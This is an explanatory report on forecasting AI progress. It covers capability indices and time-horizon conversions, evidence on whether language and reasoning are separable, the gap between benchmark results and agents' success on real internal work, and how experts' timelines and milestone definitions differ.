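Epoch AI's index ranks models by ability, but the meaning of the distances between them is less clear. Replacing each ability C with e^C would keep the models in the same order but turn a straight trend into an exponential one. A claim that progress has doubled in speed therefore depends on the scale. One such claim is METR's finding, based on a version of this index, that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before.

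The formula gives the scale some meaning. With a slope of 4, a year's progress of 0.55 units multiplies a model's odds of success by e^2.2, or about 9. This raises its score on one benchmark from 10% to 50%, and on an easier one from 50% to 90%. If the rate of progress doubles, a benchmark goes from hard to nearly solved in half the time, which people can observe without the index. But the unit depends on which tests people write. If new benchmarks mostly cover programming and mathematics, the index will mostly measure progress in those fields.

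Ho and colleagues also converted ability into the more familiar time horizon:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58).

They fitted this to about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The individual benchmarks they could test accounted for a median of 62%. Both measures rely on tasks with clear answers, so they share some weaknesses, but their agreement makes it unlikely that either trend results only from how the measure was designed.

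The conversion magnifies small errors when forecasters use it for distant dates. GPT-5 had an ability of 2.65, which corresponds to a horizon of about three hours. Three more years of growth at 0.55 units a year would raise the ability to 4.30 and the horizon to about 1,300 hours, or eight months of full-time work. With growth at the ends of its interval, 0.45 and 0.67 units a year, the horizon would be 440 or 5,000 hours. This elevenfold range does not include error in the conversion formula or a change of pace. The result also applies only to tasks like METR's. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons calculated from the index are many times longer than those measured on real work.

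## Whether language ability can be separated from other intelligence

Most of the methods so far start from how well a model predicts text. A forecast of language skill is of little use for predicting reasoning, planning or perception if these are separate abilities. But if predicting text well requires them, a forecast of language skill is also a forecast of nearly everything a model can do.

The evidence suggests that language ability is partly separable from other intelligence. Grammar is a distinct skill, which models learn early in training. Predicting text much better than grammar alone allows takes knowledge and reasoning, so models that predict better tend to have more of both. But different kinds of reasoning rely on largely different parts of a model, and they can improve at very different rates if developers train for some and neglect others.

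### Grammar and the use of language

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) divides language skill into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. It leads English speakers to say "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep", where "are" agrees with "dogs" rather than the closer noun, "bedroom". Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning logically, knowing facts, following a story or conversation, and understanding other people.

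A sentence can be grammatical without being true, and vice versa. "Every spoon in the kitchen weighs more than the moon" is perfect English, so a model that writes it has a problem with knowledge, not grammar. People who ignore this distinction may assume that a model that writes well must also think well, or that one that reasons badly can't have learned much about language.

Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had nearly reached human level in English grammar. One model, trained on about as much language as a child might hear, scored 86% on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in each pair. People score 89%. Models reasoned less reliably, and scaling up improved their reasoning less consistently than their grammar. For example, they could handle the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but had trouble inferring from it that better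 syntax would mean better semantics.

Models have since become far better at reasoning. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which fits the group's view that learning to predict text does not guarantee functional competence. But reinforcement learning needs some correct solutions to start from, so predicting text must have taught models some reasoning.

### Evidence from the brain

The case for separating language from thought rests largely on neuroscience. Researchers scan people's brains while they read sentences and lists of made-up words. The regions that respond more strongly to the sentences form the language network, which in most people lies in the left frontal and temporal lobes. The researchers then scan people doing arithmetic, solving logic problems, reading computer code, listening to music or working out what someone else is thinking. According to Mahowald and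 colleagues, the language network does not respond to these tasks. Logic, arithmetic and code activate a different set of regions, called the multiple demand network.

A brain scan shows which regions are active during a task, but not whether the task depends on them. Evidence on that comes from people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their ability to speak and understand speech, typically because of a stroke. Some can still play chess, do arithmetic, reason about cause and effect, and handle complicated social situations.

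Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson argued in *Nature* in 2024 that language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought. Fedorenko also worked with Mahowald's group and on one of the studies of models described below, so these publications are not independent. Some neuroscientists disagree. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, cite critics who think this research relies too heavily on brain scans, and others who doubt that grammar can be separated from the use of language.

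The aphasia cases also can't show whether the patients would have learned to reason without language, because adults who lose it after a stroke had already used it for decades. The cases do show that people can think without language, but a forecaster needs to know whether a model can learn to think from language. Mahowald and colleagues accept that a model can to some extent, because people put so much of their knowledge and reasoning into words.

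### What it takes to predict a text

The last line of a detective story shows why predicting text might require almost every kind of thinking. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, use this example, and an invented story makes it concrete. Someone shoots a rich man at his country house at ten past nine. The suspects are a doctor, a cook, a gardener, a lawyer and a niece, and the story ends "The murderer was the". The reader has learned that:

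- The doctor got off a train two miles away at nine o'clock and walked.
- The bullet came from above, and the cook and the gardener were on the ground floor.
- The victim had secretly cut the niece out of his will. The lawyer knew this, but the niece still expected to inherit.

| What the model can work out | Suspects left | Probability of "niece" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the next word is one of the suspects | 5 | 20% | 1.61 |
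| Nobody walks two miles in ten minutes | 4 | 25% | 1.39 |
| The killer was upstairs | 2 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Only the niece believed the death would pay | 1 likely | 90% | 0.11 |

Arithmetic, physical reasoning and an understanding of what people believe each lower a model's loss on the same word. Better grammar alone cannot bring that loss below 1.61.

A low loss doesn't prove that a model has reasoned. Writers of detective stories rarely make the most obvious suspect guilty, and a model could learn to use that pattern to guess the culprit without following any clues. Training also gives little reward for solving a single mystery, because predicting one word correctly barely changes the average loss. The pressure to reason comes from the vast number of words in trillions of tokens that reasoning helps predict, and a model will learn shortcuts first wherever they are easier.

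*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) discusses the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as when "it's cold in here" is a request to close the window. Researchers had considered this ability a prerequisite for learning language, but models start without it and acquire it while learning to predict text. *Language and Thought* (2025) concludes that strong powers of inference can arise through language alone. It warns against assuming that human thought develops in the same way, since people doubtless learn about objects and causes without the help of language, but this caution matters less for forecasting models.

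### Test scores that rise together

Models' scores in language, mathematics and coding are closely related, so a model's score in one helps to predict its scores in the others. This suggests that the abilities themselves are related. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general factor explains the pattern. Researchers now look for such a factor in models' benchmark scores, using statistical methods that find the single quantity that accounts for the most variation.

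*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) did this and compared their results with a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) contains a similar analysis.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation that one factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
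| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In people the figure is typically 40–60%. Epoch AI compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks from different fields (0.68) as between benchmarks from the same field (0.79). These correlations are the main justification for putting all models on one index.

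The number of factors depends partly on the method. Zhu mentions earlier studies that found three and eight. Zhu's own rule, chosen in advance, retained only one, but a second test suggested that one factor misses a little information. Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either one factor or three. On four benchmarks designed to resemble paid work, three factors reduced the squared error by 0.037, on a scale where always guessing the average score gives an error of about 1. This advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods.

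A single measure of general ability misses some differences between companies' models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* removes general ability from benchmark scores and names the main remaining pattern after Anthropic's Claude models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than their index predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse.

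### Why the correlation does not prove a single ability

Larger models trained on more text do better at almost everything, which is enough to make scores rise together even if the abilities have nothing else in common. Suppose four small models and four large ones take two tests:

| | Language and reasoning scores of the four models |
|---|---|
| Small models | 30 and 30, 30 and 40, 40 and 30, 40 and 40 |
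| Large models | 70 and 70, 70 and 80, 80 and 70, 80 and 80 |

Across all eight models, the correlation between language and reasoning scores is 0.94, and a single factor accounts for 97% of the variation. Among models of the same size, the correlation is zero. Differences in size can therefore make separate abilities look linked. Psychologists face a milder version of this problem, because human brains do not differ in size by a factor of a thousand, as language models do.

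Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove the effect of model size from the results of 19 tasks on a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size would predict. One factor, which partly tracked size, had accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. When Kearns included size in the analysis and replaced straight lines with S-shaped curves, the largest factor accounted for only 41%. But the S-shaped curves alone lowered the share almost as much, so the dominant factor came largely from the way the scores were scaled.

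Release dates cause a similar problem, because newer models are better at most things. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that this inflates correlations between benchmarks that cover long periods. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the factor's share of the variation common to all the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

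A large general factor remains after either correction, but this does not prove that a single ability produces it. Two models released on the same day may differ tenfold in training compute, which is usually secret. The corrections can also remove too much. If larger models are better at everything because they have more of a single general ability, subtracting the effect of size also subtracts the ability the researcher wanted to measure.

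A general factor can be useful for forecasting even if it causes nothing, as long as developers keep improving all abilities together. It becomes less useful when they concentrate on a few, which may explain a result Krakauer found on four benchmarks. One factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. However, the later group contained only four models, and with so few, the largest factor must account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are unrelated, and usually accounts for much more. When Krakauer analysed models from all periods together, one factor still accounted for more than 90% of the variation.

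### Separate parts inside a model

Researchers can also look for separate abilities inside a model, as neuroscientists do in the brain. *The LLM Language Network*, by AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, applied a comparison used in neuroscience to 18 models and found units that respond selectively to language. Disabling these units made the models worse at language. The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning.

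In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tracked this resemblance to the brain during training. They used eight models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each saved at 34 points during training on 300 billion tokens. At each point, they fitted a formula that predicts activity in people's language networks from the model's internal activity on the same text, then tested the formula on new text. The predictions' accuracy rose sharply, peaked after about 8 billion tokens and then levelled off. Scores on grammar tests followed a similar course, while scores on knowledge and reasoning tests kept rising.

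*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) found much the same with a different measure. After about 10 billion tokens of training, a model's internal activity began to predict activity in one half of the brain noticeably better than in the other. The change coincided with the model's mastery of grammar but not with its progress in arithmetic.

Eight billion tokens is about 1/2,000 of the data the K2 Team used to pretrain its flagship model. If larger models learn grammar as early, nearly all of their training goes into learning other things. A trend in grammar scores would then not help forecast the abilities of today's models, but a trend in loss still reflects gains in knowledge and reasoning.

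Hanna and colleagues searched five models for circuits, where a circuit is the smallest set of connections a model needs for a given task. They used five grammar tasks and five that required reasoning or knowledge. Grammar circuits overlapped little with the others, but they also overlapped little with each other, so the models had no single region for language. A second comparison gave more support for separation, because a circuit for one grammar task performed other grammar tasks better than reasoning tasks.

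Han and colleagues found a clearer division in a larger study of 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and identified the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to each task. They then disrupted those neurons by replacing their activity on one problem with their activity on the other, and measured how far accuracy fell on each of the other tasks.

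| Neurons disrupted | Fall in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Fall on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Mathematics, logic and code | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, had a division between language and everything else but none between the three kinds of reasoning. The division between kinds of reasoning therefore seems to come with the ability to reason, and differences in the problems' vocabulary alone do not seem to explain it.

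This is the best evidence that a model's abilities depend on separate parts of the model. But it covers only the most important neurons for short problems, and a detective novel or a programming project draws on many abilities at once. Even if the parts are separate, the abilities could still improve together with a larger training run, because a single run on one collection of text produced all four groups of neurons.

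### Differences between kinds of work

Progress has been very uneven across domains. METR found that models' time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, where a model operates programs by looking at the screen. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes in visual computer use. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

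A 40-fold gap between software and computer-use horizons is 5.3 doublings, and a 100-fold gap is 6.6. If horizons for computer use double every seven months, they will take three to four years to reach today's software horizons, or about two years if they double every four months. The gap figures describe models from 2025, so a forecaster should measure the gap again before using it. If it has stayed the same, the forecaster can apply the software trend to computer use with a delay, but otherwise computer use has to be forecast from a separate trend.

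Mathematical ability rose furthest above the general trend. In May 2026, The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. A forecast of every ability from one general trend would have been far too low for mathematics or far too high for computer use.

The unevenness does not show that reasoning is separate from language. METR attributes the gap in computer use partly to poor perception, which would also hinder a person who reasons well. Mathematics also has the advantages of being written down and suiting reinforcement learning. Perception and physical skill need their own forecasts. Among abilities that models exercise entirely through text, differences in how much developers train each one may explain much of the unevenness.

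### An experiment to tell the two views apart

Comparing existing models can't settle the question, because their size, data and release dates all vary together. A better experiment would be to train models of the same size with the same compute, changing only part of the training text, and then give each model the same tests of grammar, mathematics, social reasoning and planning.

| Change to the training text | Result if abilities are separate | Result if they are one |
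|---|---|---|
| More mathematics | Only mathematics improves | Social reasoning and planning improve too |
| More stories about people's motives | Only social reasoning improves | Mathematics and planning improve too |
| Sentences of each text in random order | Grammar and reasoning both hold up | Grammar holds up, reasoning gets worse |

The last change tests whether models learn to reason by predicting text. In a shuffled detective story, every sentence is still grammatical, but the clues no longer lead to the ending. All the models would need the same reinforcement learning afterwards, in case reasoning comes from that stage instead. The results could well be mixed. For example, training on extra mathematics might improve planning but not understanding of people, and the experiment would then show which abilities a forecaster can group together.

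Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained some models to match human brain activity poorly while still predicting text well, and compared them with otherwise similar models that matched it well. The poorly matched models did substantially worse on over 200 tasks covering grammar, meaning and reasoning, so models that predict text well can still differ a great deal in what they can do. But the training that reduced the match may have done other damage, and the experiment was not designed to show whether one ability can improve without the others.

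A decisive experiment would need models large enough to reason, since GPT-2 shows no division between kinds of reasoning. It would also need several training runs for each version, because luck affects which abilities a model learns, and these runs would make it expensive. When a developer trains a new model much more heavily in one field, forecasters can more cheaply check whether its scores in other fields also rise above their previous trends.

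## From test scores to real work

A forecast can predict a model's test scores correctly and still mislead people about how they will be able to use it. The tasks that AI agents reliably finish for staff at OpenAI and Google are much shorter than the agents' test results imply. Some of this gap comes from differences in how companies and testers measure success, but much of it is probably real.

### How test tasks differ from work

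A typical test task comes with all the necessary information, states exactly what the agent has to produce, and lets a program grade the result. For example, an agent might have to write a function that sorts dates correctly in twelve given cases. At work, someone might hear only that customers find the booking page confusing. They would have to find out which customers and why, learn how the page works, and decide when it is good enough.

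Automatic grading also misses much of what makes work usable. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent tried to solve 18 real problems from two large open-source software projects. The projects' own developers had taken 20 minutes to four hours to solve each one, and had written tests for their solutions. The agent passed those tests on 38% of the problems, but none of its solutions was ready to use, because of faults such as missing documentation or untidy code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, also found that models did much worse on "messier" tasks, those with more of the complications of ordinary work.

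### What agents finish inside OpenAI and Google

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave figures for the tasks its researchers hand to coding agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The share rose from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

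Nobody timed people on these tasks. For an earlier report in the same series, published in September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would have needed and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If those were mostly open-ended tasks, the published rates are too high for research as a whole.

Estimates of how long AI-assisted work would have taken without AI can be far from the time people would really have spent. Epoch AI had language models make such estimates for the work of 41 contributors to OpenAI's public Codex software. For 8% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026, the models estimated that the day's work would have taken more than 24 hours. Epoch AI treats such figures as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently.

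The rise from 23% to 46% also has two possible causes, better agents and a change in the tasks researchers delegated. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of the total, overall success would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers could instead have delegated harder tasks as their trust grew, which would have lowered the overall success rate. Giving the March tasks to the October agents would separate the effect of better agents from the effect of different tasks.

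Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon has comparable data on work inside Google. Naam compared OpenAI's and Google's data with test results, using 80% horizons instead of 50% ones. His ratios imply a horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The two published success rates allow a rough check of the OpenAI figure. The table uses METR's curve for success against task length, fitted to the two rates at the middle of their bands, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

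| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because such a curve fits any two points perfectly and the 80% figures come from extending it to tasks much shorter than two hours. But the 16-minute figure is close enough to Naam's 12 minutes to suggest that he read the data correctly.

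### Tasks that need judgement

A program can't grade a research proposal or a philosophical argument, so METR used people to grade such work in its November 2026 update. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

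Models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rates newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet METR's minimum standard and still not be one its staff would want to run.

Two verbal grades given a year apart cannot show how fast models are improving, and the graders' standards may have changed in between. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A forecaster can still estimate the probability that METR's staff will adopt a model's design by a certain date. The staff could also compare models with people by grading designs from both without knowing whether a model or a person made each one.

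AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test closer to a whole research project. Researchers wrote down the main questions from two of their own unpublished papers, and agents with thousands of dollars' worth of computing credit tried to answer them. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished. They fell short, though two papers are a very small sample.

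The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's own researchers also criticised their agents' judgement in interviews. They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Poor judgement in one generation of models is therefore weak evidence about the judgement of the next.

### Naam's comparison and four replies

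Naam argues that widely used charts of AI progress badly overstate what agents can do at work. He converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons and compared these with the companies' internal data. At 80% success, the converted horizon was 33 times the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. At a factor of 33, an internal horizon of 12 minutes corresponds to a test horizon of about 6.6 hours. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

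A large lead by Anthropic cannot explain the factors of 33 and 41, because they compare each company's internal results with the estimate for its own model. But if Anthropic is far ahead, data from its competitors understate the best models, which may explain why the gap is larger when Naam uses the best model from any company. That model's converted horizon was 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure.

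A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so a lead large enough to make it up would be about 20 months of progress, even if horizons double every four months. Anthropic has not published comparable data. It reports that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" here means that Claude did most of a task under human supervision, and the figure is based partly on Claude's own ratings.

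Converting index scores into hours magnifies errors, so the gap might come from the conversion. The gap can be checked without the index by starting from GPT-5, whose 50% horizon METR measured directly in 2025 at 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as its 50% ones, which gives GPT-5 about 27 minutes at 80%. Fourteen months later, in October 2026, OpenAI's best model would have reached 1.8 hours if horizons doubled every seven months, or 5.2 hours if they doubled every four. That is 9 to 26 times the internal figure of 12 minutes, so most of the gap remains without the index, though the index may exaggerate it.

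A more serious objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in a machine it cannot reach, or to make an unworkable idea work. Test designers try to remove such tasks. Impossible tasks matter a great deal at 80% success, because if they make up more than a fifth of all tasks, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. The next table repeats the earlier calculation, but assumes that a fixed share of OpenAI's tasks is impossible and leaves those tasks out.

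| Impossible tasks | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Test horizon (6.6 hours) divided by October's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 24 |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 15 |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 9 |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 4.5 hours | 1.5 |

Only the last row nearly closes the gap, and it is implausible. Agents succeed at 79% of the monitoring tasks, so at most 21% of them can be impossible. But if 20% of tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would have doubled about every six months instead of barely growing. Naam's evidence for slow progress is therefore weaker than his evidence for a gap. OpenAI could test this by having researchers mark which of the tasks the agents failed were possible.

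The last reply is that the test horizon and the internal horizon measure different things. In OpenAI's figure, a task counts as a success only if nobody stepped in. Stepping in may take only a minute, and test tasks rarely require it. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. The agents were therefore useful on many tasks that count as failures in the November figures.

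The time a task takes also depends on how well the person doing it knows the project. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that contractors new to METR's own software took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in it as its maintainers did. An agent also starts as a newcomer. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time needed by a researcher who knows the project, a task it rates at 12 minutes could take an outsider one to three and a half hours. Test tasks require little background, so their lengths do not include this extra time.

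Measurement errors could account for some of the rest. ErnestScribbler calculated that METR's human times might be off by a factor of 2.3, which could reduce 33 to 14, depending on the direction of the error. Errors in OpenAI's estimated task lengths would also shorten its 80% horizon, because some long tasks would be counted as short and lower the success rate for short tasks.

Together, these replies could shrink the factor of 33 to ten or less. Much of the gap they explain still reflects real obstacles, because users do give agents impossible tasks and work on projects with years of history. Naam is right that a test horizon greatly overstates the length of the jobs people can safely hand over. But he has not shown that progress on real work is slow. Success on OpenAI's longer tasks rose quickly, though part of that rise may come from the change in what people delegated.

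### Converting a forecast into a statement about work

Suppose a forecaster expects the best model to have a 50% horizon of 40 hours on software tests, and a company wants to know which programming tasks it could hand over to that model. Getting from the forecast to an answer takes four steps.

1. **Choose the reliability.** If the company wants four successes in five, the 80% horizon applies. It is about a fifth of 40 hours, or 8 hours. A requirement of 99% would shorten the horizon much further, by a factor of about 200 with the curve in the earlier worked example, and few tests are large enough to check such a high rate.
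2. **Match the kind of task.** A software forecast says little about other work. Even two kinds of test can differ by more than Naam's factors, as software and visual computer use do in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). For judgement, no horizon is available to convert.
3. **Adjust for the workplace.** OpenAI's data suggest dividing by about 24 if the company delegates tasks as they come. That leaves 20 minutes. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible and staff can weed them out, dividing by 9 leaves 53 minutes. A task with complete instructions and good automatic tests is closer to the benchmark and needs a smaller adjustment.
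4. **Add the cost of checking.** An agent that usually succeeds can still waste time if its mistakes are hard to find.

The fourth step needs a formula. Let t be the time a person would need for the task, s the time to write instructions, c the time to check the result, p the agent's chance of success, m the share of failures that the check misses, and d the time lost to each missed failure. If the person redoes the task after every failure they notice, the expected human time is

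s + c + (1 − p) × ((1 − m) × t + m × d).

In an invented example, a task takes a person three hours, the agent succeeds 46% of the time, and the instructions take ten minutes.

| Time to check | Failures missed | Expected human time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | None | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 90 minutes | None | 3 hours 17 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 10, each costing 20 hours | 3 hours 12 minutes |

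Only the first case saves time. If its work can be checked quickly and thoroughly, an agent can be worth using even if it fails more often than it succeeds. This helps explain why OpenAI's researchers value agents so highly despite their modest success rates. The Rundown AI describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

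People can often make checking faster by preparing for it. The Decoder describes a researcher who used GPT-5.5 to speed up hifiasm, a program that assembles genomes from short fragments. The researcher first built a test set-up with separate data for developing and validating the changes. The model then cut the running time on real human data by nearly 15%. The time the researcher spent deciding what counted as a correct result still belongs in s.

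The company in the example would forecast that the model will probably complete, without help, four out of five ordinary programming tasks that take its staff 20 to 50 minutes. The adjustment comes from research work at one company in October 2026, so the forecaster should replace it when newer figures appear. A trial on 50 of the company's own tasks is better still, although a measured success rate of 80% would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. If the agent does far better or worse than the forecast, sorting the failures into impossible tasks, missing background and plain errors will show which step to correct.

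## What experts expect and why they disagree

In late 2026, some well-informed people expected AI to surpass the best human experts within about a year, while others thought it would take until the middle of the century. Trends alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on how long they last and on methods nobody has invented yet. Forecasts differ partly because people are answering different questions. Much of the remaining difference comes from disagreement over whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgement, whether AI speeds up AI research, and whether developers still have to discover a basic method.

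### How researchers collect opinions

Survey forecasts are very sensitive to wording. In a large survey in autumn 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been close.

Wording also affects how much people think AI already helps them. Anthropic staff's informal figure of a 12-fold speed-up, for example, came from emoji reactions to polls. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) checked such claims by asking what a company would give up to keep the speed-up. Because adding researchers has diminishing returns, Tadepalli calculates that making each one seven times faster is worth about as much as having 49 times as many. A company with even a sevenfold speed-up should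 therefore prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI.

But in the OpenAI survey described earlier, the median answer was only 40% of headcount, which by the same calculation implies a speed-up of 1/√0.6, or about 1.3-fold. The figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI's question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. But a question about a trade-off makes people think about all their work, whereas a question about speed may remind them of the job that went best.

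Standing panels survey the same people repeatedly, which shows how their views change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments). Experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 raised their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

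Forecasts also depend on who is asked. When the panel forecast the year AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on software tasks, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts expected a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes 1.2 doublings, so their two answers imply a doubling time of about three years, compared with four to seven months in recent trends. They may have answered each question separately instead of extending a single trend. Superforecasters are not necessarily more reliable than experts. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress even more than AI experts had.

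Another question asked what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. A forecaster who is certain that progress will fall between two of these descriptions might still expect 30% of the panel to choose "rapid". That forecaster would answer 30% without believing that rapid progress has a 30% chance of happening. *Introducing LEAP* records that the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics pointed out this confusion between the panel's expected vote and the probability of rapid progress. Critics also objected that even the "slow" description involved very capable AI, which left no suitable option for anyone who expected less.

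Scenario models break one large guess into several smaller ones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes how the AI Futures Project forecasts when coding will be automated. The preferred method takes the speed-up that AI gives software engineers, subtracts 1, and assumes the result doubles at regular intervals. Suppose, as an invented example, that the speed-up is now 3, coding counts as automated at 33, and the doubling time is six months. After subtracting 1, the value must grow from 2 to 32, which takes four doublings, or two years. If today's speed-up is really 1.5, the value must grow from 0.5 to 32, which takes six doublings, or three years.

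Changes to such inputs have shifted the group's forecasts substantially. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Three months later, the project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had lowered the required 80% time horizon from three years of human work to one. The lower requirement takes 1.6 fewer doublings to reach, which is about six months if the horizon doubles every four months.

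Public debates show the reasoning behind forecasts, although organisers tend to choose people with strong, opposing views. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They disagreed less than Patel had expected. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

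### Different milestones under similar names

Forecasters use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "superintelligence" to mean quite different things. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares the definitions behind several forecasts and points out that one of the boldest, the prediction of "AGI 2027" in investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, has no definition. The AI Futures Project defines its milestones in more detail, most recently in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

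| Source | Milestone | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | A leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
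| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI | A commercial system beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 (experts' median), if before 2100 |
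| Benaich, October 2026 | AGI | Not defined | 2027 |

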